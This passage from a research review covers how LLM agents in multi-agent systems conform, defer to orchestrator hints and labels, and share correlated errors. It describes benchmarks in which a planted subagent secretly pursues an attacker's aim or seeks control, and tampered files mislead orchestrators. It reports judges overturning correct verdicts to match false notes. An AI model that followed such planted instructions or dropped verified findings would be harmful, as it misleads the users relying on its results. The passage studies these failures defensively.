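| Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 41.3% |
| Two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 35.5% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 85.9% | 43.3% | 86.7% | 59.1% |

Without a judge, every pair did worse than a single agent. Adding a judge to pairs raised accuracy and roughly halved the collapse rate. Part of that fall comes from how the rate is measured, because a judge has to choose and can't leave a disagreement unresolved. In the group of three, accuracy and the collapse rate both rose with a judge, so the rates with and without a judge may not be based on comparable sets of disagreements.

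Yao and colleagues then used eight system prompts to vary how agreeable the debaters were. The "troublemaker" at level 1 puts accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing, but it isn't told to be contrary. The "peacemaker" at level 8 tries to please the other agents, even if that makes its answers less accurate.

Pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% across 45 combinations of prompts, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Pairs with one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1% across 81 combinations. These gaps are small, and the test has only about 1,200 questions, so chance can easily move a score by a point. Comparing the best and worst of dozens of combinations also exaggerates the difference. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way made little difference.

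Many of the best groups combined agreeable agents ("peacemakers") with independent ones ("troublemakers"). This makes sense because a disagreement ends well only if the agent with the right answer keeps it and the agent with the wrong one gives it up. Two peacemakers may both give way, and two troublemakers may both refuse to. A mixed pair can settle, but this helps only if the troublemaker is usually right. But mixing wasn't always best, since the top Qwen and Llama pair consisted of two troublemakers.

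The study is less convincing about why agents change their answers. A separate model rated how far each debater merely echoed the others, and these ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. But the rater was told to look for agents that had changed their answers to match others, so the two measures overlap. Neither measure distinguishes agents that agree for the sake of agreement from agents that treat another's answer as evidence.

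### The opposite mistake

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured how often models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones after seeing their peers' answers. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 questions, then saw answers from six scripted peers, again without reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

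Difficulty probably explains some of this imbalance, since the questions a model first got wrong are likely to be harder. The lack of reasons may also contribute, because an answer given without an explanation can make a model less confident in its own answer without showing it how to solve the problem.

Of the four models, Gemma-2-9B gave up the smallest share of its correct answers when a unanimous group was wrong (18.4%), but it corrected only 5.0% of its mistakes when the group was right. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and corrected 98.2% of its mistakes, so its final answers are about as accurate as the unanimous group's. Gemma's tendency to keep its answers is therefore an advantage only when it is more accurate than the group.

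This is a problem for remedies that simply make agents stick to their answers. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider before giving a final answer, the models became less likely to change their answers, including when their peers were right.

### Do the newest models conform?

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) found conformity in all six recent models it tested, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each model filled in a blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten others had all picked the word it chose less often.

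With ten others, the share of trials in which models chose that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if they often wrote it themselves. The average rise was 30 points for a word they had never written that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero for one with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33 points, and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73.

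Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so these models gave up a preference rather than a correct answer. The results still suggest that plausible errors are the most likely to spread by agreement. A subagent would probably reject a claim that the office printer causes the double charges, but it may be much readier to accept a wrong diagnosis that, like its own, fits the logs.

### When the orchestrator supplies the answer

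An orchestrator can create the same pressure with one sentence in a task message, such as "The retry code is causing the double charges; please confirm this." If the subagent agrees because of that sentence, and the orchestrator takes the agreement as confirmation, their mutual sycophancy has led them to settle on a guess that neither has properly checked.

Such sentences easily get into task messages because the orchestrator has to summarize the conversation for each new subagent. In *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a forum post about Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, Nikolay_Kolev complained about what the parent agent added to its subagents' prompts. Someone explained in a reply on the Cursor forum that the parent agent was following its instructions to include all the necessary context.

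*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that judged whether another agent had completed a task. The judges could inspect the other agent's files, query its databases and run tests. The researchers added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, one judge reversed 40% of its correct verdicts because of the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but still failed the work.

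In most of the two Claude models' reversals in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to match the note. Both models also reversed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. Reasoning helped the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, but here more investigation did not keep the judges from deferring to a confident claim by an apparent expert.

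The note had much more effect when it was worded as a statement that something was true than as a request to check it. It had about twice as much effect in the judge's instructions as in the middle of the record the judge was reviewing. An orchestrator's guess also reaches a subagent in its instructions, although an orchestrator may not carry the same authority as a human expert.

A subagent's confirmation may be weaker evidence if the orchestrator has given it a hint. Suppose the orchestrator's guess has an even chance of being right, and a subagent with no hint would judge it correctly 90% of the time. Without a hint, a confirmation should make the orchestrator 90% confident. In one set of Brown and colleagues' tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. If a hint from the orchestrator had the same effect, the subagent would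 confirm a true guess 93% of the time and a false one about 26% of the time. A confirmation would then justify only 78% confidence.

The orchestrator may also be too ready to accept what its subagents report. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents decide whether to accept research papers after reading each paper and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the decision the paper had actually received, and one specific review supported it. Depending on the model, the agents followed the vague majority in 20% to 71% of cases.

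Some of them might have reached that decision anyway, so the researchers also had each model decide from the paper alone. Compared with that baseline, the vague majority had no effect on Claude Opus 5 but made GLM-5.3 reach the decision 47 percentage points more often. If a model like GLM-5.3 were the orchestrator, three subagents that repeated its guess about the retry code could outweigh one that had found the queue problem.

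To avoid this, the orchestrator can send the subagent its observations without its guess. For example, it can say that the double charges began after the upgrade and ask what the charges have in common. Course slides from UT Austin apply the same idea to code review by giving the reviewer the changed code without its author's explanation. Leaving out the guess doesn't guarantee a neutral reading. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers differently when the description of the subject changed, and their conclusions shifted towards the model's prior beliefs.

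Another remedy is to warn the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues added a line saying this, which cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

The orchestrator can also assign rival explanations to different subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends this for debugging, and *Claude Code Swarms* argues that exploring one theory first biases the rest of the investigation. Neither source gives measurements, and a subagent assigned to the retry theory may still tend to confirm it. But if the double charges have a single cause and each subagent confirms a different one, the orchestrator will at least know that some of them are wrong.

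## Do orchestrators follow the evidence when subagents disagree?

Assigning rival explanations to different subagents exposes disagreements, but the orchestrator still has to settle them. Suppose the retry subagent blames its code and proposes switching retries off, while the database subagent reports double charges with no retry near them. A careful engineer would leave retries on until someone had explained those charges. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators are this careful.

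### The TrustFork benchmark

Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios. In each, a user asks for ordinary work, such as freeing disk space, but the task involves material that would cause harm if an agent followed it, such as a web page, a saved note or an add-on that someone has tampered with. The orchestrator can't inspect or change the files itself. It can only assign work to four subagents, read what they return, and decide whose advice to follow and who may make changes.

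One of the four subagents has a private instruction to ignore the risk, pursue the attacker's aim or seek more control. The other three serve the user. Depending on the task, the orchestrator must consult exactly two of them, must consult all four, or may choose for itself.

Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrator models from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families, using up to three harnesses for each model. The resulting 16 systems produced 27,826 valid runs.

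The harness shows the orchestrator a label for each subagent, which may give the model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks show true labels, some hide them, and others swap or reverse them. A label can change while the model behind it stays the same, so an orchestrator that weighed only the evidence would ignore the label.

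### How often contradicted advice prevailed

The main measure is, among runs where another subagent's evidence contradicts the risky advice, the share in which the orchestrator still adopts the advice or lets it guide an action. This share averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems, from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in the OpenClaw harness to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode.

The 72% average covers only runs in which risky advice was contradicted. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the advice still prevailed, or 2.7% of all runs. At an average rate of 72%, there would be about 1,050 contradicted runs in total, or about 65 per system, so a system's rate of 100%, for example, may rest on very few contradicted runs.

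Adopting risky advice doesn't always lead to harm, either. Kimi-K3 followed contradicted advice in 92.0% of cases, yet it had the lowest final harm score of all 16 systems. In one run, it based its decision mainly on the risky report but still refused to download the untrusted code.

Orchestrators that received safer reports did not always make better decisions. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6-Luna received slightly safer reports than the stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, but followed contradicted advice in 75.1% of cases, compared with 48.6% for Sol.

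A language model judged the runs, including whether reports contradicted each other. On the main measure, it agreed with human experts in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 out of 1. The judge is therefore reliable enough to show a large effect, but small differences between systems should be given little weight.

The risks are also artificial, because every task contains a subagent with a bad instruction. The subagent that merely ignores risk is the closest match to an honest mistake. When orchestrators chose whom to consult and received unsafe advice from this kind of subagent, the risk carried through to the end in 26.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% when the subagent pursued the attacker's aim, so a hostile motive seems to make little difference to whether the risk carries through.

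A more serious limit is that the subagent that objects is usually right in this setup, because three of the four subagents serve the user. An orchestrator can't assume this in a real disagreement. The 72% figure doesn't measure how often an orchestrator would drop sound advice because of a mistaken objection.

### Where the safer report gets lost

An orchestrator may act on bad advice because it never asked for better advice, rather than because it ignored it. When orchestrators in OpenCode could choose which subagents to consult, they received no evidence against any report in 73.2% of tasks. Consulting all four subagents reduced this share only to 48.8%, perhaps because a subagent with a narrow job may never come across the danger.

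Sometimes the harness fails to deliver the evidence. A safer report reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode and 51.3% in Pi, but only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. In one run, a subagent was inspecting an add-on when it hit a limit on model calls, and its findings never reached the orchestrator. Another subagent installed the add-on, and the orchestrator checked only that the files existed.

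The harness may not explain the whole difference, because the only orchestrators Mao and colleagues tested in OpenClaw were GLM and Minimax models. In that harness, GLM-5.2 received a safer report in 61.0% of tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.0%.

In other runs, the orchestrator receives the safer report but overrides it. When orchestrators consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer report was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. With all four consulted, orchestrators adopted an unsafe claim in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8% when they chose which subagents to consult.

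These failures need different remedies. If nobody asked the database subagent about the double charges, the orchestrator should ask. If the subagent's report was lost, the harness should flag that it is missing, so that the orchestrator doesn't assume the subagent agrees. Improving the orchestrator's judgement helps only when it has received the report.

The report also has to arrive in time. When all four subagents reported and the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks. When the orchestrator corrected course after the first action, the risk carried through in 56.5%. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

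### What the labels changed

Reversing the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family and vice versa, raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky report from 25.9% to 74.6%. Some tasks require the orchestrator to consult all four subagents, so these percentages can't cover every task and probably describe those in which it had a choice.

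The effect on what happened next was smaller. With reversed labels, the risky report governed an action in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Real family ties mattered too, since in mixed groups the subagent from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split would give it. (Soffer and colleagues found a similar preference for an agent's own group among peers.)

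The label may not be the only cause of these changes. In all three of the paper's side-by-side examples, the set of models behind the subagents changed along with the label. In one, the risky subagent also moved from slot D to slot A, and orchestrators in the published runs usually called A first. Some of the threefold increase could therefore come from the subagents' order or the models behind them.

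Other experiments give better evidence that labels alone affect judgments. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's writing under true and false names. Claude's preference score fell from 60% under its true name to 18.5% when its writing was labeled as Gemini's.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that a source label can outweigh a real difference in quality. They had 12 agent models search for items, such as products or papers, that met a user's requirements. If an item came from a preferred source and its rival from a disfavoured one, the models chose it about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item.

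The preference weakened when Song and colleagues hid the source or supplied missing information about the items. An orchestrator may likewise rely most on a label when the report leaves out the evidence. Using a different model as the orchestrator may not help much, because *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources are strongly correlated.

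### Three defences against misleading labels

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator in all three harnesses. One replaced each label with a neutral letter and removed model names from the reports. Another kept the labels but guaranteed they were true. The third required a subagent to check current evidence before making each change.

They scored eight kinds of failure in each harness, which gave 24 comparisons with the undefended system. Final harm is a severity score from 0 to 100, so a positive change in the table means more severe harm.

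| Defence | Comparisons improved | Change in final harm, OpenCode | Change in final harm, OpenClaw | Change in final harm, Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide identity | 20 of 24 | +0.5 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| Guarantee identity | 11 of 24 | +6.5 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| Check before acting | 14 of 24 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Hiding identity helped most consistently, probably because the orchestrator then had little to judge by except the content of the reports. The largest gains were in noticing risks. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) likewise found that agents in a debate paid more attention to the content of arguments when they couldn't see who had made them.

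Still, harm at the end of a run rose slightly in two of the three harnesses with identity hidden. The comparison also leaves out the main measure, so it doesn't show whether the orchestrator became less likely to follow contradicted advice.

Guaranteeing each model's identity increased final harm in every harness. A true label can stop one model from posing as another, but a genuine frontier model can still read a tampered file and give bad advice. The guarantee may only make the orchestrator trust that advice more.

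Checking before acting is a much weaker safeguard than having another agent derive the claim again, because the subagent making the change can do the check itself by completing an approved read-only operation first. The rule improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where safer reports often failed to arrive. It also more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds.

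### When one subagent really does know more

Hiding every difference between subagents would be a mistake if one of them has better information. In the payments case, the database subagent may be the only one that has looked at the queue. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of four models make good use of a better-informed member. The groups had no orchestrator and decided by majority vote after four rounds of discussion.

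In one task, the group ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one member had the experts' reasoning. The group's error was 55.6% larger than that member's when nobody knew who the expert was and 58.6% larger when everyone did, so identifying the expert didn't help. In two similar tasks, groups did worse when their members proposed more compromises between the expert's ranking and their own.

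Pappu and colleagues also report losses of up to 41.1% on standard test questions. The largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and it is measured against the share of questions that at least one of the four models got right. That share was 47.5%, while the group scored 28%, so the loss is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41%. That group did not know which model was the expert on each question. When it did know, it scored 36%, which reduced the loss to 24% and beat the best single model's 29%. Groups can therefore make some use of an expert, at least when they have to choose an answer rather than agree on a ranking.

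Compromise is a particular risk when an orchestrator writes up a diagnosis. "Retries and the database upgrade both contributed" would fit both reports, even if only the queue is at fault. The tendency to compromise also has a benefit, since a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

The opposite mistake is to defer to an agent because of its assigned role. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which agents with medical roles discussed a question and the system combined their views. In 28.76% of cases, the system used an agent's role as a substitute for evidence. In one case, two specialist agents held to the same reading of a pelvic scan, but the agent that combined the reports chose another reading because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". That role came from a prompt, so it was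 weak evidence that the agent was better at reading scans.

An orchestrator can avoid both mistakes by asking what each subagent has seen. The database subagent's claims about the queue deserve more weight if it opened the queue's records and can quote them. Its title, "database expert", is a much weaker reason to believe them.

### Facts that only one subagent has

An orchestrator can weigh a fact only if a subagent mentions it. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks in which the facts shared by all the agents point to the wrong answer.

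In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, so two nearby towns look better. But only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two each know half of why the tunnel is unusable. The group must combine these facts to see that the hill is the right choice.

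Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Li and colleagues mainly kept tasks that agents nearly always fail without the hidden facts.

To find the cause, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew at the start. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them. Adding a "secretary" that summarized the discussion after each round raised the score only to 24.1%. An orchestrator that only summarizes its subagents' reports has the same weakness, since it can't include a fact that no subagent reported.

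Full disclosure would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that subagents are meant to keep out of it. For GPT-4.1, sharing less worked nearly as well. When each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong, the score rose to 80.0%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same method reached 72.7%, about the same as the secretary's 71.3%.

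An orchestrator could ask for the same two things in every task message. The retry subagent would then have to name something that counts against its diagnosis, and might mention that it had never looked for double charges that occurred without a retry.

### What an orchestrator drops when it merges reports

A fact can reach the orchestrator and still be missing from its conclusion. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks and had another model score how well they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Overall, the models were weakest at combining results. Some tasks involved finding the cause of a software failure from logs and other records, which is close to the payments problem. The best orchestrator scored only 10 out of 100 on these, though the main weakness there was in assigning the work.

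Correct reports are more likely to lose when they are outnumbered, and adding subagents can make it harder for them to change the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked cases in which a minority of agents began with the right answer. With three agents, the minority's answer prevailed in 7.87% of all cases and lost in 11.37%, so when a minority started out right, it won about 41% of the time. With seven agents, it prevailed in 2.50% and lost in 17.70%, a win rate of about 12%.

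Zhu and colleagues found that the final answer kept a wrong majority view over a correct minority one in 5.11% of their medical cases. The rate was 3.75% when the system first combined the reports, but more than 17% in later rounds. Later rounds may contain more of the difficult cases, so the increase doesn't prove that repeated discussion caused it. The rates are also uncertain, because a language model audited the cases, and medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures they checked across all categories.

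Merging can also remove a detail without any agent deciding against it. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) describes a team of agents preparing a software release. One agent specifies a version that has passed verification, another specifies a different version, and the agent that writes the release file uses the second without mentioning the first. The file is complete and valid, so checking the final product doesn't reveal the omission.

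To measure such losses, they placed a distinctive identifier in one agent's message and checked whether later agents repeated it exactly. Agents that merged several reports lost it 1.6 to 5 times as often, per step, as agents that passed work along a single chain. The four models they tested were fairly small, and their exact-match test counted a paraphrase as a loss. Some agents may also have had good reason to leave the identifier out, but someone who reads only the merged report can't tell whether an agent rejected a detail or forgot it.

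Mazumder and colleagues suggest that the merging agent should repeat the constraints it receives, but they have not tested this. In the payments report, the orchestrator would have to state that some double charges had no retry near them, even if it still blamed the retry code.

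## How much should it count when several subagents agree?

If all three subagents in the payments case report that the retry code causes the double charges, the orchestrator should be more confident than if only one had reported it. How much more depends on how likely the three were to make the same mistake.

### What one report is worth

Start with a single report. Before it arrives, the orchestrator gives the retry diagnosis a probability of 0.3. If the retry code really is at fault, the subagent will report this with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the subagent will blame it anyway with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the orchestrator should hold after reading the report. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

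odds after the report = odds before × *P*(report | claim true) / *P*(report | claim false).

The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The report multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which gives odds of 1.93 and a probability of 66%.

The subagent's false-alarm rate (0.2) matters more here than its detection rate (0.9). A subagent that never missed a real fault would raise the probability only to 68%, while one that wrongly blamed the code half as often would raise it to 79%. The most useful question about a report is therefore how easily the subagent could have written it if the claim were false.

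If the other two subagents report the same thing independently, each multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, and the probability reaches 97.5%. Independence means that once you know whether the retry code is at fault, knowing one subagent's report doesn't help you predict the others. If the other two merely repeat the first report, they would have done so whether it was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 66%.

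Bayes' rule also distinguishes results that a majority vote treats the same. A subagent that clears the retry code multiplies the odds that the code is at fault by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. If two independent reports blame the code and one clears it, the probability that it is at fault is 52%. A majority vote would accept the retry diagnosis, but the orchestrator should treat it as only slightly more likely than not.

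### Between a copy and an independent report

Most reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exactly what such reports are worth in a simple model. Each report is right 65% of the time, and three reports come from one source, which may itself be wrong. The dependence between them is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The last column follows from their weights:

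| Dependence | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Probability they justify, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

These weights would differ somewhat for subagents with different error rates. As a rough guide, though, if three reports on the retry code counted as 1.7 independent ones, they would raise the orchestrator's probability from 30% to about 85%.

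A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving models six reports from two sources, along with the numbers needed to calculate the right answer. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the instruction perfectly, and the typical error in its probabilities rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but it improved them when the reports were copies.

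An orchestrator has a harder problem than these models did, because nobody tells it how dependent its subagents' reports are.

### The case for voting

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

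The theorem works because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near *p*, which is more than half. If *p* is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong for the same reason.

Language models often break the independence condition, since they tend to err on the same questions. To measure this, count an agent's error as 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. The correlation between two agents' errors is

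φ = (*P*(both wrong) − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. For example, if two subagents are each wrong on 30% of questions, independence would make them both wrong on 9%. If they are both wrong on 17%, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.38.

For *k* agents, φ is the average over all pairs, and the effective number of votes is

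*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With φ at 0.38, three subagents are worth 1.7 votes. As *k* grows, their combined worth approaches 1/φ, so any number of such subagents would be worth at most 2.6 votes.

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary from question to question as much as the correlated voters' share does. It is a summary and doesn't replace Bayes' rule. For the three reports in Shao and colleagues' model, it gives 1.88 votes at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, slightly more than the exact values of 1.70 and 1.27.

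### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes.

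The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is far below the roughly 99.98% expected if they were independent, but well above the 63.1% for pairs on which they disagreed. An orchestrator that sees unanimous reports therefore has good reason to become more confident, but not certain.

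Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their estimated reliability. Across four datasets, the methods that worked consistently closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. Changing the weights can't produce a correct answer when all the judges have made the same mistake.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

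On other tasks, the equivalent number of independent votes is similar or smaller. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models, which makes the three worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the signals had been independent. For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from one model were typically worth 1.08 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models were worth 1.65.

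### Why a thousand votes may not be enough

Correlated errors can affect a very large vote in two different ways that can have the same effective number of votes. Suppose each voter is right on 70% of questions overall. In the first case, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each voter gets 85% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. In the second case, one question in ten is misleading, and each voter gets 25% of the misleading questions and 75% of the others right. In both cases, the votes on any given question are independent.

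In both cases φ is about 0.11, so the formula gives the same number of effective votes. But when the questions are a mix of easy and hard, a large enough group is almost always right, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong even on a hard question. When some questions are misleading, a large group gets nearly all of those wrong, so it can't do better than 90% overall. Extra voters lower accuracy on the misleading questions: a majority of three is right only 16% of the time, compared with 25% for one voter.

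*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version of this. If something all the voters share sometimes makes them more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters can't bring the majority's error rate below a certain floor. If it never does, correlation only slows the approach to certainty. The retry diagnosis could easily be a question on which subagents are more likely to be wrong than right, because any model that reads the code will see a plausible way for it to charge a customer twice.

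Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the floor for a model in which each error depends on a shared difficulty and on private noise. With infinitely many voters, the error rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where ε is each voter's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that produce the errors, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. On medical questions, they measured an average ρ of 0.55. Voters that are each wrong 20% of the time would then still be wrong together 12.8% of the time, even with the best possible rule for combining their votes.

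### Questions that every agent gets wrong

A vote can't produce an answer that no voter gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to put an upper limit on accuracy. Let β be the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Any system that chooses one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, is right on at most 1 − β of the questions.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. This puts β at 5.2% and the ceiling at 94.8%, although with only 17 such problems the true β could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems. A group of three of these models would have a ceiling no higher than that of the full 67, because removing models can only add problems that all the remaining models fail.

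The ceiling doesn't apply if the orchestrator builds a new answer from several reports. Each subagent might blame the wrong component even though the facts in their reports together point to the queue.

Chen also proves that φ does not determine β. Two groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often all the models in the group fail together. On the mathematics problems, an estimate from pairwise correlations put β at 2.1%, less than half the measured rate. A developer who wants to know β therefore has to grade the models on a sample of similar tasks.

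The format of the question also matters. For each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked the questions again, all the models failed on 10 of them. Part of the difference is luck, since with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. A subagent looking for the cause of a fault has no list of options, so the result without options is the better guide.

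The same kind of luck affects a result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026). On 98.4% of their multiple-choice questions, at least one of 15 models was right. They take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers, but if 15 models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

In the same study, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

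### What voting does well

These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the correct answers. An orchestrator usually doesn't know in advance which subagent is best. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three redundant agents looked for hazards. Voting protected the system from the weakest agent but did not clearly beat the strongest.

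Voting works well against errors that one agent makes and the others don't. Suppose a subagent misreads a log on one run in five, and these slips are independent. A majority vote of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 6%. The runs can be done in parallel, and nobody has to judge the subagents' reasoning. But the subagents have to answer before they see one another's reports, or conformity will make their errors more alike.

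A split vote is useful too. Kohli's judges were much less accurate when they disagreed, so an orchestrator with a limited budget could check the disputed claims first.

The orchestrator also needn't act on a bare majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models to choose thresholds for cases where accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one aren't equally harmful. Correlated errors change how much evidence a given number of votes provides, so they can also change the best threshold. If the orchestrator switched off retries by mistake, customers would lose their second payment attempt, so it might reasonably require unanimity before doing that but only a majority to keep investigating.

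A stricter threshold mostly makes the system answer less often, though, and it does nothing about an error that all the subagents share.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

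Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. This may be because good models have stopped making careless mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong are mainly those that mislead all models.

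Relying on a model from a different developer for a second opinion is risky. Among Kohli's judges, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and choosing the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can help so little. They rearrange the definition of φ to give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

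*P*(both accept) = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

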